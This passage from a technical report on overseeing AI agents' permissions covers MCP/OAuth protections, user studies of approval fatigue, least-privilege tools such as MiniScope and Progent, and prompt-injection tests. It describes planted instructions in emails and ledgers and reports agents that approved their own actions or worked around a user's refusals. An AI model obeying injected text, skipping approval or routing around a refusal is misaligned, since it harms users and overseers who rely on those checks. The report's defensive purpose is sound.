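*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) pursues a similar aim without waiting for providers. Its system, ConLeash, lets a person type a limit in ordinary words and enforces it while an agent works. Sixteen people, nine of whom already used agents every day, tried it in sessions of about an hour. A group that small and experienced can't show how well most employees would write such limits.

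### Protecting tokens and the consent screen

Short-lived access tokens give a thief less time to use them, but they help much less if the thief also gets the refresh tokens. Even a short lifetime can leave enough time to steal data, since copying Cloudflare's support cases took three minutes.

MCP also limits where a token works. The software must state which server a token is for, and a server must reject tokens issued for any other server. A token stolen from the calendar connector shouldn't give access to the mailbox, although Model Context Protocol notes that this requires support from the authorisation server. The limit wouldn't have stopped the Drift thefts, because the attackers used each token at the service it was meant for.

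Another rule protects the consent screen. Some MCP servers act as go-betweens, connecting many programs to one outside service. The go-between may use a single identity with that service, and after the employee's first approval, the service may save a cookie in the browser so that the employee doesn't have to approve access again. An attacker can exploit this by registering a program with the go-between and sending the employee a link. When the employee clicks it, the outside service detects the cookie and skips its consent screen, and the go-between sends the attacker a code that they can exchange for a token.

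To prevent this, MCP requires a go-between to get the employee's consent separately for each program. The consent page must show the program's name, the scopes requested and the address that will receive the result. Someone may have obtained access even if the employee never saw such a page, so an overseer should check the connections on record.

### One list for the organisation

Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional MCP extension that became stable in June 2026, moves the access decision from each employee to the company's identity provider, the system that signs staff in to their work accounts. An administrator approves a connector once and chooses which groups can use it. When an employee signs in to the assistant, the identity provider checks the policy and issues a short signed statement of who the employee is. The assistant's software exchanges the statement for an access token.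 The administrator gets one list of approved connectors and one record of access decisions.

However, the employee no longer sees a consent screen. Model Context Protocol presents this as an advantage, because repeated requests are tiresome and lead people to find workarounds. But that screen was the only place in the OAuth process where the employee would have seen what the assistant could do. A company that adopts the extension should show employees this information another way, preferably before the assistant first uses their accounts.

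Central control makes access easier to withdraw, but the withdrawal doesn't take effect instantly. Model Context Protocol describes revocation through the identity provider as immediate, but Anthropic, whose Claude products support the extension, says that when a user leaves the organisation, their access tokens remain valid until they expire. Claude doesn't use refresh tokens in this arrangement, so a service that issues one-hour tokens limits the delay to an hour.

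Adoption is at an early stage. At the June launch, Okta was the first supported identity provider, and Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code could use the extension. The Model Context Protocol project listed seven services that supported it, including Asana, Figma and Atlassian, although Atlassian described its support as a private beta. A company whose mail provider doesn't support the extension still needs the ordinary consent screen and the provider's account page.

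A central list could cover at most four of the office assistant's eleven grants, the ones that come from connectors. The other seven, including the shell, the saved calendar rule and the database key, don't depend on OAuth consent.

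## Choosing between prompts, standing rules and automatic review

OAuth determines which accounts the office assistant can reach, but not whether it should use them for a particular action. The assistant's software can ask the employee each time, as it does before sending mail. It can apply a rule the employee saved earlier, as it does for calendar changes. Or it can show each proposed action to a second language model, which allows it or refers it to a person. Commercial agents offer all three methods. Even with a good inventory, an overseer still has to choose one for each grant.

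### A comparison over one simulated day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared the three methods in a study of 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel preparations. Everyone saw the same 18 actions, described in plain language with the data, recipient or amount involved. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the tasks, which Yan calls overreach. For example, the assistant proposed to read the person's bank transactions, permanently delete an old timesheet and announce publicly that the person was travelling.

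One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight run and referring ten to the participant. The third group set four rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each rule, they could choose to allow such actions, be asked each time or never allow them.

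| | Approval of each action | Review by a model | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with standing rules than with approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points lower than with model review (3.2 to 25.8). The first difference means that the rules let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person in a single day. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups, so the better-protected groups weren't just refusing everything.

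The reviewing model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. Flagging every questionable action gives limited protection if the person alerted then approves it. The model in this study couldn't refuse an action itself, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers that can. Reviewers in real products can also miss risky actions. Yan cites a stress test in which automatic permission systems failed to refer some of them when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

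### Why the rules gave less protection

The participants mostly wrote rules that left the decision for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories.

Across the group, the assistant attempted 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the "ask" rules turned 199 into prompts. People approved 133 of those prompts, and these approvals account for most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

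People who had written rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for people who were asked to approve every action. They approved each of the seven overreaching actions more often. For example, they approved reading private messages in 17 of 23 cases, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that saw every action.

This gap could arise partly because the strictest people chose "never" and so didn't see the prompts. But that can't explain all of it, because even if the 31 automatic blocks count as refusals, 60% of the overreach in the rules group went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. Yan couldn't determine the cause. People who had just set limits may have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed a check, but the study didn't test this.

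Choosing "ask" was often reasonable, because three of the categories contained both necessary and unwanted actions, and "never" would have blocked something useful. Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful there. But people had no way to know which requests were coming, and 23 of the 35 still chose "ask" for that category.

People also changed their minds once they saw a specific request. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later received a prompt for the matching action, and they approved it in 24 of them.

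Participants reported feeling in control under all three methods, with no reliable difference between them. A company that surveyed its staff about an agent's permission system could therefore get reassuring answers even if the system protected them poorly.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

The sessions took about 11 minutes, and nobody's money or messages were at risk. People might take more care with their own bank account, or they might take less care after six months of prompts.

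Only the first recruits were randomly assigned to the three groups. Yan later recruited more people for the rules group alone, to bring its size closer to the others. Without those later recruits, 94 people remained and the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points. This is reassuring, although only 16 of those people were in the rules group. The difference between rules and individual approval also remained significant after a correction for making several comparisons. The difference between rules and model review did not, so the evidence that rules did worse than model review is only suggestive.

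In this study, "overreach" means an action the task hadn't called for, which isn't necessarily harmful. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which people approved in 98 of 109 cases and many would probably appreciate. The result holds without that call. For the other six actions, people approved 32% of prompts when they saw every action, 40% after model review and 61% under their own rules.

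The four categories were very broad, and narrower rules might work better. "Never send anything to people outside the company" is easier to commit to than a single decision about all sending and publishing. Yan suggests that software could propose such rules from past approvals. For example, it could offer to allow messages to a recipient the person has approved several times, while still asking about new recipients. The screen could also show examples of the prompts that an "ask" rule would produce, so people know they are postponing a decision.

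### Sorting tools by their consequences

A rule such as "never delete anything" works only if the software can identify which tools can delete things. Yan built a program to do this and tested it separately from the experiment, where every action already had a fixed category. The program sits between an agent and an MCP server and gives a language model each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The model then labels the kinds of action the tool can take, the sensitivity of the data it handles, and whether its effects reach other people, money or the physical world.

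Three people labelled 120 tools by hand. Yan used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it. The model matched the human labels on the main action for 90.0% of the test tools, but on the complete set of actions for only 69.0%.

The model got every label right for 72.5% of the 120 tools. Simpler methods did worse. Searching for words such as "delete" got 43.3% right, and sorting tools into broad read, write and admin levels, as many OAuth scopes do, got 16.7% right. An overseer who infers consequences from such scopes will often be wrong.

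Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Referral didn't help more because the model usually assigned high confidence to its wrong answers, and only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the program's confidence threshold.

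The labels also varied between runs. When Yan classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels in different runs, while ten clear tools received the same labels every time. The 120 tools were chosen to include hard cases, so the error rate for ordinary tools may be lower. But Yan didn't test tools with misleading descriptions, which an attacker would use. A company could use such a model to draft the "action" field of its manifest, but a person should confirm the entries for powerful tools.

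The program labels what a tool can do in general and doesn't inspect each call. This is a serious limitation for the office assistant's shell, which can list files with one command and delete them with the next. Even checking each command may not be enough. Lecture slides from UT Austin point out that allow, ask and deny rules apply to an agent's tool calls but not to what a program does once it is running. If the employee approves a command that runs a report script, the approval covers everything the script does, including any connection to the customer database.

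The slides recommend separating preparation from execution. The agent first works out the exact changes and recipients, and a person approves that plan. The software then checks that nothing has changed before carrying out the plan. For the office assistant, the employee would approve "send these 40 customer records to this address" instead of a script's name.

### What commercial agents offered in mid-2026

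Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026 and found that the products tended towards extremes. Some prompted the user constantly, and the usual alternative was automatic review that the user could barely see or adjust.

| Agent | How it handled permissions | What the user could change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked before every action that had a permission setting | The researchers found no way to approve actions in advance |
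| ChatGPT, agent mode | Acted freely in a remote browser, including in Gmail | The researchers found no permission settings for the browser |
| Codex | Asked by default, with optional review by a model | Model review could be on or off, but only for all tools in a session together |
| Claude chatbot | Asked under "Needs approval", but sometimes approved an action itself | Each action could be set to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" |
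| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to folders | A reopened session kept its access, with no way to revoke it in the app |

The Claude chatbot's undisclosed approval, described earlier, was for an email draft. The browser's log marked the request as needing no approval, and when the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the log is stronger. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted to stop these automatic approvals had to block the tool entirely.

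An unrequested draft does little harm, but an overseer who copied the setting into a manifest would record an approval step that the agent sometimes skips. Cowork's wording wrongly implied that starting a new task would end the old one's folder access. The researchers found that the only ways to end the access permanently were to use the computer's own security features, where available, or to uninstall the app.

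These tests used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and the products may have changed since. OpenAI's help pages now describe app permissions that determine when ChatGPT asks for approval, so the finding about its chat mode may be out of date. An overseer can repeat the researchers' procedure on the current version of any agent by granting it access to a test account, trying the same task under each setting, then revoking access and trying again. The last step should include reopening an old session as well as starting a new one.

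Michael and Roesner also found gaps in the alternatives researchers have proposed. Of the 21 systems they surveyed, 12 tried to reduce the effort of setting permissions, 11 gave their policies a precise formal basis, and 12 enforced decisions by fixed rules or the user's own answers instead of a model's judgement. None did all three. Only six clearly let people change or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Commercial products did better here, despite Cowork's problem.

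Removing a permission from a dashboard may not end the access it gave. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), one of the surveyed systems, has a dashboard that lists every permission the user has granted, but these permissions can overlap. If the employee lets the assistant read October's calendar and later lets it read the whole year, removing the October permission changes nothing, because the second permission still covers October. The system leaves users to manage such overlaps. A better dashboard would show what access remains after each removal.

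### Approval fatigue

People who use agents for a living find it hard to keep up with frequent prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds cancelled out the speed of using an agent.

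The respondents are probably less cautious than these figures suggest, since people tend to overstate their own caution. The same paper cites a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of a coding agent's requests may be sensible, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but it does mean that a dangerous request arrives in the middle of a long run of harmless ones.

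Practitioners tried to save their attention for requests that seemed risky. In the survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access.

That preference is sensible for a single request, but it can mislead someone who considers requests one at a time. An agent that can read a file can leak it once it also has a way to send data out, as with the salary file and the web address. Neither request looks alarming on its own, and only a record of how the grants combine would show the employee why the second one matters.

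Refusing a request may not keep an agent within the limits the user intended either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the work another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The paper recommends that software distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

If the employee refuses to let the office assistant email a customer's address to a supplier, the assistant can still put the address in a calendar invitation, which the saved rule approves automatically. The email prompt shows only one of the assistant's four ways to send data out. An employee who knows about all four can forbid sending the address to the supplier by any of them.

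When asked what they wanted, 57.9% of respondents chose lasting records or audit logs and 56.1% chose finer controls over permissions or resources. One interviewee wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active, which is close to an inventory. The researchers recruited volunteers through personal contacts and social media, and the study focused on coding agents, so office workers might answer differently.

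### Predicting what a person would decide

If people tire of answering permission prompts, software could learn to answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this idea in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025). They had 205 people train an imaginary assistant by each responding to 20 scenarios in which it requested permission to share data with tools. For each type of data, participants chose to share always, share once, refuse once or refuse always. In five scenarios, the requests also included data that the task didn't need.

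Although every question carried a warning that the assistant or its tools might ask for too much, 97.0% of participants shared unneeded data at least once. They shared a piece of unneeded data 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, compared with 38% when they recognised that it wasn't. The researchers didn't control who held which belief, but the gap suggests that people decide better when they know what a task requires.

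Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict the "always" and "never" decisions. It combined each person's earlier answers with those of people who had answered similarly.

| Situation | Share of decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No earlier decisions from the person | 66.9% |
| Decisions from one to four earlier scenarios | 77.7% |
| All the available earlier decisions | 85.1% |
| Only predictions made with high confidence, covering 25.9% of requests | 94.4% |

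People had granted about 69% of the requests in the data, so a program that granted everything would have scored slightly higher than the first figure. It would also have granted every request that people refused, whereas the model wrongly granted 30.6% of those, and still 15.2% with a full history. If software acted only on its confident predictions, people would have to answer about three-quarters of the requests.

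Accuracy here means agreement with what a person chose, not with what the task needed. Since nearly everyone shared too much at least once, a model that predicted their choices perfectly would also share too much. Repeated approval may also reflect tiredness or a deadline instead of a preference, a problem raised in the practitioner study. An assistant that learned from twenty hurried clicks might conclude that the employee wanted it to stop asking.

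In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing designs with simulated users, because testing every design on people would be slow. They evaluated six permission assistants in three scenarios, each with three kinds of simulated user. They found that user input could greatly strengthen privacy and security, that AI help could reduce the mental effort of deciding, and that no design was best in every situation.

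This result is compatible with Yan's experiment, in which people approved a great deal of overreach, if input helps only when the person answering is attentive. Brigham and colleagues also conclude that designers have to allow for permission fatigue. Simulated users make it easy to compare many designs, but tests with them can't establish how often a real employee would notice a bad request.

### Applying the findings to an inventory

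None of these studies gave a full inventory to some overseers and withheld it from others. Yan's participants saw a clear description of each action, but no group saw a list of everything the assistant could reach. The studies therefore can't show whether an inventory leads to better decisions, or directly test the argument that oversight requires one. Yan's experiment would be easy to adapt by giving half the participants a list of the assistant's grants before they write their rules. The researchers could then compare how many people in each group chose "never" for private information and how much overreach they later approved.

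The studies affect how a reviewer should read the "approval" field of a manifest. In the office assistant's manifest, sending mail and running shell commands are both marked "ask each time". A reviewer should treat both as access that depends on somebody's attention, not as safe grants, because even in the best-protected group, Yan's participants approved 40% of the overreach they saw.

An inventory can also help people replace "ask" with a firm decision. People can't foresee what a general rule about "private information" will cover, but they can readily choose "never" for a customer database if they know that the assistant can reach it and that no part of the employee's job needs it. For the office assistant, the choices might be as follows.

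| Action | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move a meeting between colleagues | Standing "allow" rule | It happens often and is easy to undo |
| Send mail or a calendar invitation outside the company | Prompt that shows the recipient and the full text | It can't be undone, and the right answer depends on the message |
| Run a shell command in the project folder | Model review, with a prompt for anything it refers | Prompts for every command would soon become routine |
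| Take an action at night that needs approval | Pause until morning | Nobody is there to answer |
| Open the customer database | Standing "never" rule | No task needs it |

The first two rows require splitting the saved calendar rule, which currently treats moving a meeting and inviting a stranger the same way. The last row is harder to implement because a rule that covers only tool calls would not stop a script in the project folder from using the key. The company would have to remove the key or block the shell's connection to the database.

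## Reducing the grants by least privilege

The surest way to keep the office assistant out of the customer database is to revoke its access. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states the general principle of least privilege, that every program and every user should hold only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

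Fewer grants also make a shorter inventory, which more people will read. But moving a meeting requires different grants from answering an email. If an agent holds only the grants its current task needs, they will change every few minutes, and the inventory could soon be out of date.

### Cutting the list

A company can apply the principle in five steps:

1. Start the agent with no grants.
2. Write down its tasks, and add only the access each task needs.
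3. After a trial period, compare the access it holds with the access it has used.
4. Examine each unused grant, and remove it unless somebody can name a task that needs it.
5. Give every remaining grant an expiry date, so that it ends unless someone renews it.

The office assistant already has its grants, so the company would begin by comparing them with what the assistant has used. Suppose 90 days of logs show that it used six of its ten listed grants: reading mail, sending mail, the calendar, the startup hook, the nightly job and the saved calendar rule. The company would then examine the other four.

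| Unused grant | What the reviewer learns | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shared drive | The employee opens shared files without the assistant | Remove |
| Fetch web pages | Nobody can name a task that needs it | Remove |
| Run shell commands | The assistant runs a script for the annual accounts every January | Remove now, and grant again for one day in January |
| Keep a memory file | The file is empty | Turn off |

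Without the shell, the assistant can no longer read the database key or edit the startup script. The key still shouldn't stay in the folder, because the assistant will get the shell back in January. A developer's script may depend on the key, so the company should issue a new one, store it where the assistant can't read it, and cancel the old one. For the rest of the year, the number of paths from private data to the outside world falls from twenty to four.

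### Why usage alone can't decide

Software that removed every permission unused for 90 days would have removed access needed for the annual accounts. *The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock, Cloudflare, August 2026) cautions that an unused permission "may cover a rare recovery path". A longer trial period would catch annual tasks, but it would leave excess access in place for longer.

An agent's use of a grant doesn't prove that the grant is needed either. The nightly job ran 90 times in 90 days, but the employee may have stopped reading its results months ago. Silverlock points out that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, so repeated requests are also poor evidence that an agent needs more access.

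The comparison can also be too coarse. The assistant read mail every day, so that grant counts as used, but it may have opened only the past month's messages while having access to ten years of mail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends applying least privilege at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which file or recipient the call specifies, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. A reviewer who compares only the names of grants will miss excess access at most of these levels.

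### How much excess access programs hold

In an earlier paper, *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt and colleagues compared the permissions that 940 Android apps requested with those their code could use, and found that about a third requested too many. Because they examined code instead of usage logs, they counted a permission as needed even if someone used the feature that required it only once a year. A reviewer can't work out which permissions an agent needs by reading its code, because the model chooses its actions as it runs.

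For cloud accounts, even finding out which permissions apps request is difficult. Longo, Verna and colleagues collected details of more than 8,000 Microsoft 365 apps for *Lost in Permissions* (2026), and only 1,069 disclosed both a description and a list of permissions. When the researchers installed a Wikipedia app through three official channels, only one showed the user any information about the app's permissions.

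Longo and colleagues sorted the apps into 24 topics by their descriptions and looked for apps whose permissions differed from those of similar apps. Many requested organisation-wide access with no clear connection to their purpose, such as reading and changing the directory of users. Permissions with similar names can grant very different access. `User.Read` covers the signed-in user's profile, while `User.Read.All` covers everyone in the organisation. Comparing similar apps finds unusual requests, which aren't always excessive, and would miss an unneeded permission that every calendar app requests.

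Some agent connectors also had more access than their advertised features required. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found six such cases among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they checked. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and its calendar connector requested scopes that allowed 12 operations when it needed 5. The extra scopes let them change and delete mail and events, although ChatGPT's interface described both connectors as read-only. The companies may have changed these connectors since.

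*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) reports that agents running 500 generated tasks used on average only about 5% of the tools available to them. The agents made only 447 tool calls, fewer than one per task, and an agent with 17 tools uses about 6% of them if it makes one call, so the low percentage may mean that the tasks were short. It is still hard to justify giving a shell to an agent that has only been asked to summarise a document.

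### Searching for the smallest sufficient set

MiniScope, built by Zhu and colleagues, sits between an agent and its connected accounts and starts with no permissions. The agent submits a plan, such as listing messages and opening one. MiniScope finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers the plan and asks the user to approve any new ones. It refuses calls outside the approved scopes and never gives the agent the real credentials.

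A search is necessary because a service may accept several different scopes for the same operation, as Google Calendar does for 24 of its 37 operations. MiniScope gives each scope *s* a cost, which by default is the number of operations it allows. It then chooses scopes to minimise

Σ cost(*s*) · *x*(*s*),

where *x*(*s*) is 1 if it selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't, and at least one selected scope must cover each planned call. Language models were less reliable at this. Commercial models found the best answer 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%.

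In one example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains a planted instruction to delete it afterwards. Deleting needs a broader scope than replying, so the user gets an unexpected request for permission and can refuse it. But once the user has approved a scope for sending mail, MiniScope won't stop the agent from writing to the wrong person.

MiniScope added 1–6% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it prompted the simulated user for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious that user was. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks it stopped or how many tasks agents completed with it.

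A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) generated tasks from the tables Microsoft and Google publish of what each permission allows. For about 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks, Xu found at least two sufficient sets that couldn't be reduced further, each allowing something the other didn't. Real agents' tasks may differ from these generated ones, so agents may meet this problem more or less often.

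For example, an agent can read details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, with either of two scopes:

| Scope | Operations allowed | Services reached | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

The `bigquery` scope gives the agent access to less, but the other scope lets it change less. A program that counts operations, as MiniScope does by default, would choose `bigquery` without displaying the alternative. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which is sensible because the better choice depends on whether the company worries more about leaks or damage.

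Leaving the choice to a model works less well. When Xu offered six leading models a mixture of minimal and larger sets, they chose a minimal one 99.0% of the time, but in 22.1% of decisions another option was no worse on any of Xu's four risk measures and better on at least one.

### Limiting each call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits which tools an agent can call and what each call can contain. Based on the user's request, a language model writes rules such as "search mail, but only for this sender and subject". Ordinary software then checks every call against the rules and blocks any they don't allow.

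In Progent, the model can propose new rules after each step. A program called a solver compares them logically with the old rules to check whether they allow anything extra. Narrower rules take effect automatically, while broader ones need approval. Suppose an email contains a request for the agent to summarise recent messages and post the summary to Slack. The agent needs approval to read more mail and post to Slack, but Progent can then restrict the posts to the user's own account without further approval. If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, following it would need a broader rule and another approval.

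Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Agents still completed about as many ordinary tasks. The researchers had set Progent to approve every broader rule automatically, to imitate a careless user, so human review did not contribute to these results.

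When a person reviewed the rules instead, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval. That result depends on the reviewer recognising bad rules, but participants in Yan's experiment approved at least 40% of the overreach they were asked about. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that Progent's guarantees hold only if the rules are correct and complete, and that malicious text in a tool's result may lead the model to loosen them. The approval step prevents this loosening only if the reviewer rejects the update.

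Attack tests can make a defence look better than it is, because an attack also fails when the agent's model ignores it. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether five defences would allow calls that the agent never made. They generated 10,471 such tests from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and gave more weight to unneeded calls that would do more harm.

When Anthropic's Sonnet 5 wrote the rules, Progent allowed 10.3% of the unneeded access by this weighted measure and 90.2% of the needed calls. Agents completed 87.6% of tasks with or without it. Listing the right tools without limiting their details would have left 35.5% of the unneeded access open, and Claude Code's automatic review left 30.1%. In one task, the agent had to change a rent payment to 1,200. Progent allowed this but would also have allowed a change to 0.01. An overseer who read "can update the rent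 payment" would have had no reason to suspect that.

Tight limits can also stop useful work. AC4A left about as much unneeded access open as Progent, at 11.1%, but task completion fell from 85.6% to 50.5%. A company choosing a system should therefore check how often it blocks legitimate work as well as how many attacks it stops.

### Limiting tools by type of task

AgentWarden, which Sidik and Rokach released in April 2026, sorts each session into one of six types, such as summarising or email, based on the user's first message. It shows the agent only the tools for that type and blocks the others. For summarising, this cut the number of tools from 15 to 4. A separate filter checks each call for dangerous commands.

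This made the list much shorter, but the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Task completion also changed little, from 90.7% to 89.7%. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks hide instructions in what tools return, while AgentWarden controls the calls an agent makes. That explanation is incomplete, because a hidden instruction causes harm through a later call. Matching tools more closely to tasks would probably have helped. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, a list of exactly the tool names each task needed would have allowed only 99 of 609 attacks.

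AgentWarden was also supposed to learn from experience the smallest set of tools needed for each type of task. In production testing, the learned policy allowed only memory search for every type of task, and the system had to fall back on hand-written rules. Training had rewarded the policy for exposing few unused tools, which is a poor goal if the agent then can't do its job.

AgentWarden's figures can't be compared directly with Progent's, because the tests used different models to run the agents.

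### Temporary grants

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much access agents hold when they don't need it, counting one point for each unneeded permission at each step. Suppose the assistant reads an invoice, adds the due date to the calendar and emails the supplier, and each step needs a different permission. If it holds all three permissions throughout, it scores two points at every step, for a total of six. If it receives each permission when needed but keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission instead ends with its step, the total is zero.

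They compared four arrangements across 12 constructed workflows:

| Arrangement | Average points | Points from permissions kept after their last use |
|---|---|---|
| Full access throughout | 117 | 13 |
| The task's permissions throughout | 26 | 13 |
| Each permission granted when needed, then kept | 13 | 13 |
| Each permission ends with its step | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the researchers told the system exactly what each step needed. The last column is more informative because it shows that delaying a grant until it is needed still leaves old access in place unless someone revokes it. MCP's procedure for requesting scopes as they are needed has this weakness.

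Yu and colleagues also ran a small model on one simulated email task. A planted instruction to send a second message succeeded in all nine runs where the agent kept its permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. The agent completed the original task every time. One task can't show how well this works elsewhere, but it shows how an expired permission can stop an attack even after the model has been fooled.

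Asking the employee to approve every short-lived grant would bring back approval fatigue, so software has to issue and end these grants under a policy people have agreed on beforehand.

### Enforcement outside the model

Silverlock argues that software outside the model should do most of the work of limiting an agent's access, and that human approval should be rare. A company would write a template for each kind of task. One template might let a finance agent read two ledgers and post a summary to one channel. Each run would get a credential that expires when the task ends. Separate controls on the agent's tools and its network connections would check every action. People would approve new or changed templates, and a few high-risk actions even when a template already covers them.

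An agent's access can also shrink during a task. In Silverlock's example, the finance agent collects a report from a payment company. Before the agent sees the report, the software closes the agent's connections to that company and to vendor support. When the agent later follows a planted note in a ledger and tries to attach the full account history to a support case, it fails because the connection to vendor support is closed.

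Cloudflare sells network services of the kind this design needs, and the paper gives no test results. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) also describes a similar design, in which software separates the actions a model proposes from the actions the host program authorises, but it claims no formal safety guarantees. Progent's results without human review are better evidence that outside enforcement can provide much of the protection.

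But someone still has to review the policy, because software will enforce a bad template as reliably as a good one. Silverlock's proposal partly reflects this need. Software would propose changes based on past use, and a policy owner would decide whether to adopt them for future tasks.

This is realistic because a company has far fewer kinds of task than individual runs. The policy owner needs a readable description of each template and needs to consult people who know the work. Otherwise, a security reviewer might remove shell access in October without knowing that the January accounts depend on it.

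### Showing an upper limit

When an agent's grants change from minute to minute, overseers need a stable list. The company can show them the most that the agent could be granted during a task, alongside what it holds now. The manifest would record this ceiling and who approved it, and a log would record each temporary grant. The manifest would then change only when somebody changed the policy.

Silverlock sets a ceiling on the agent's access at the start of each task. The ceiling includes only access that the template allows and that both the person who started the task and the agent service already have, minus anything the data's owners forbid. The agent can hold less than this, but getting more requires a newly authorised task. In Progent, an approval can broaden the rules during a task, so they aren't a ceiling in this sense. An overseer should check whether a displayed limit can rise,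 and who can raise it.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes software that sets a coding agent's maximum access before the agent reads any project files or tool results, so text planted in them can't influence that maximum. Sub-agents can't receive access beyond it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) limits a receiving agent to the resources, actions and kinds of data that both its own limits and the delegator's allow, and requires it to obey both sets of bans on combining actions. Access therefore can't widen as it passes from one agent to the next.

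For the office assistant, the ceilings might look like this:

| Task | The most the assistant can hold | When the access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a message | Read mail, and send one reply after the employee approves it | When it sends the reply, or after an hour |
| Arrange a meeting | Read the calendar, change events and invite colleagues | After 10 minutes |
| Prepare the nightly summary | Read mail and the calendar, and send a summary to the employee only | After 30 minutes |
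| Prepare the annual accounts | Run one script in a clean folder without network access | After one day in January |

Below the table, the screen should show that no task can open the customer database, read the shared drive or fetch web pages. It should also list the startup hook and the nightly schedule separately, since both remain in place between tasks.

A security reviewer should then combine the rows, because one task can leave information where another can read it. The nightly summary may contain private calendar entries, and it arrives in the mailbox that the assistant reads when answering a message. A reply could therefore disclose those entries, even though the ceiling for answering a message doesn't include the calendar.

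## Checking the inventory against the running agent

The company's inventory was accurate on the day someone checked the office assistant. Since then, the vendor has updated the assistant's software, outside services have changed, and the assistant has edited some of its own files. Changes like these can make an inventory inaccurate even though nobody has edited the inventory itself.

### How an accurate inventory becomes false

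An inventory can be wrong in three ways. It can omit a grant that the agent holds, list a grant that the agent doesn't hold, or misstate what one of the agent's actual grants allows.

| Change | Example for the office assistant | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | A software update adds a tool for uploading files | Omission |
| Changed tool | The web tool starts sending page requests through another company's server | Description |
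| Wider scope | The mail provider adds deletion to a scope that the assistant already holds | Description |
| Edited hook | The assistant rewrites the script that runs at startup | Description |
| Reused session | A reopened session keeps access to a folder that the employee thought was closed | Omission |
| Removed grant | The employee disconnects the shared drive and tells nobody | Excess |
| Configuration error | An administrator blocks the database for the wrong computer, and the inventory lists it as blocked | Description |

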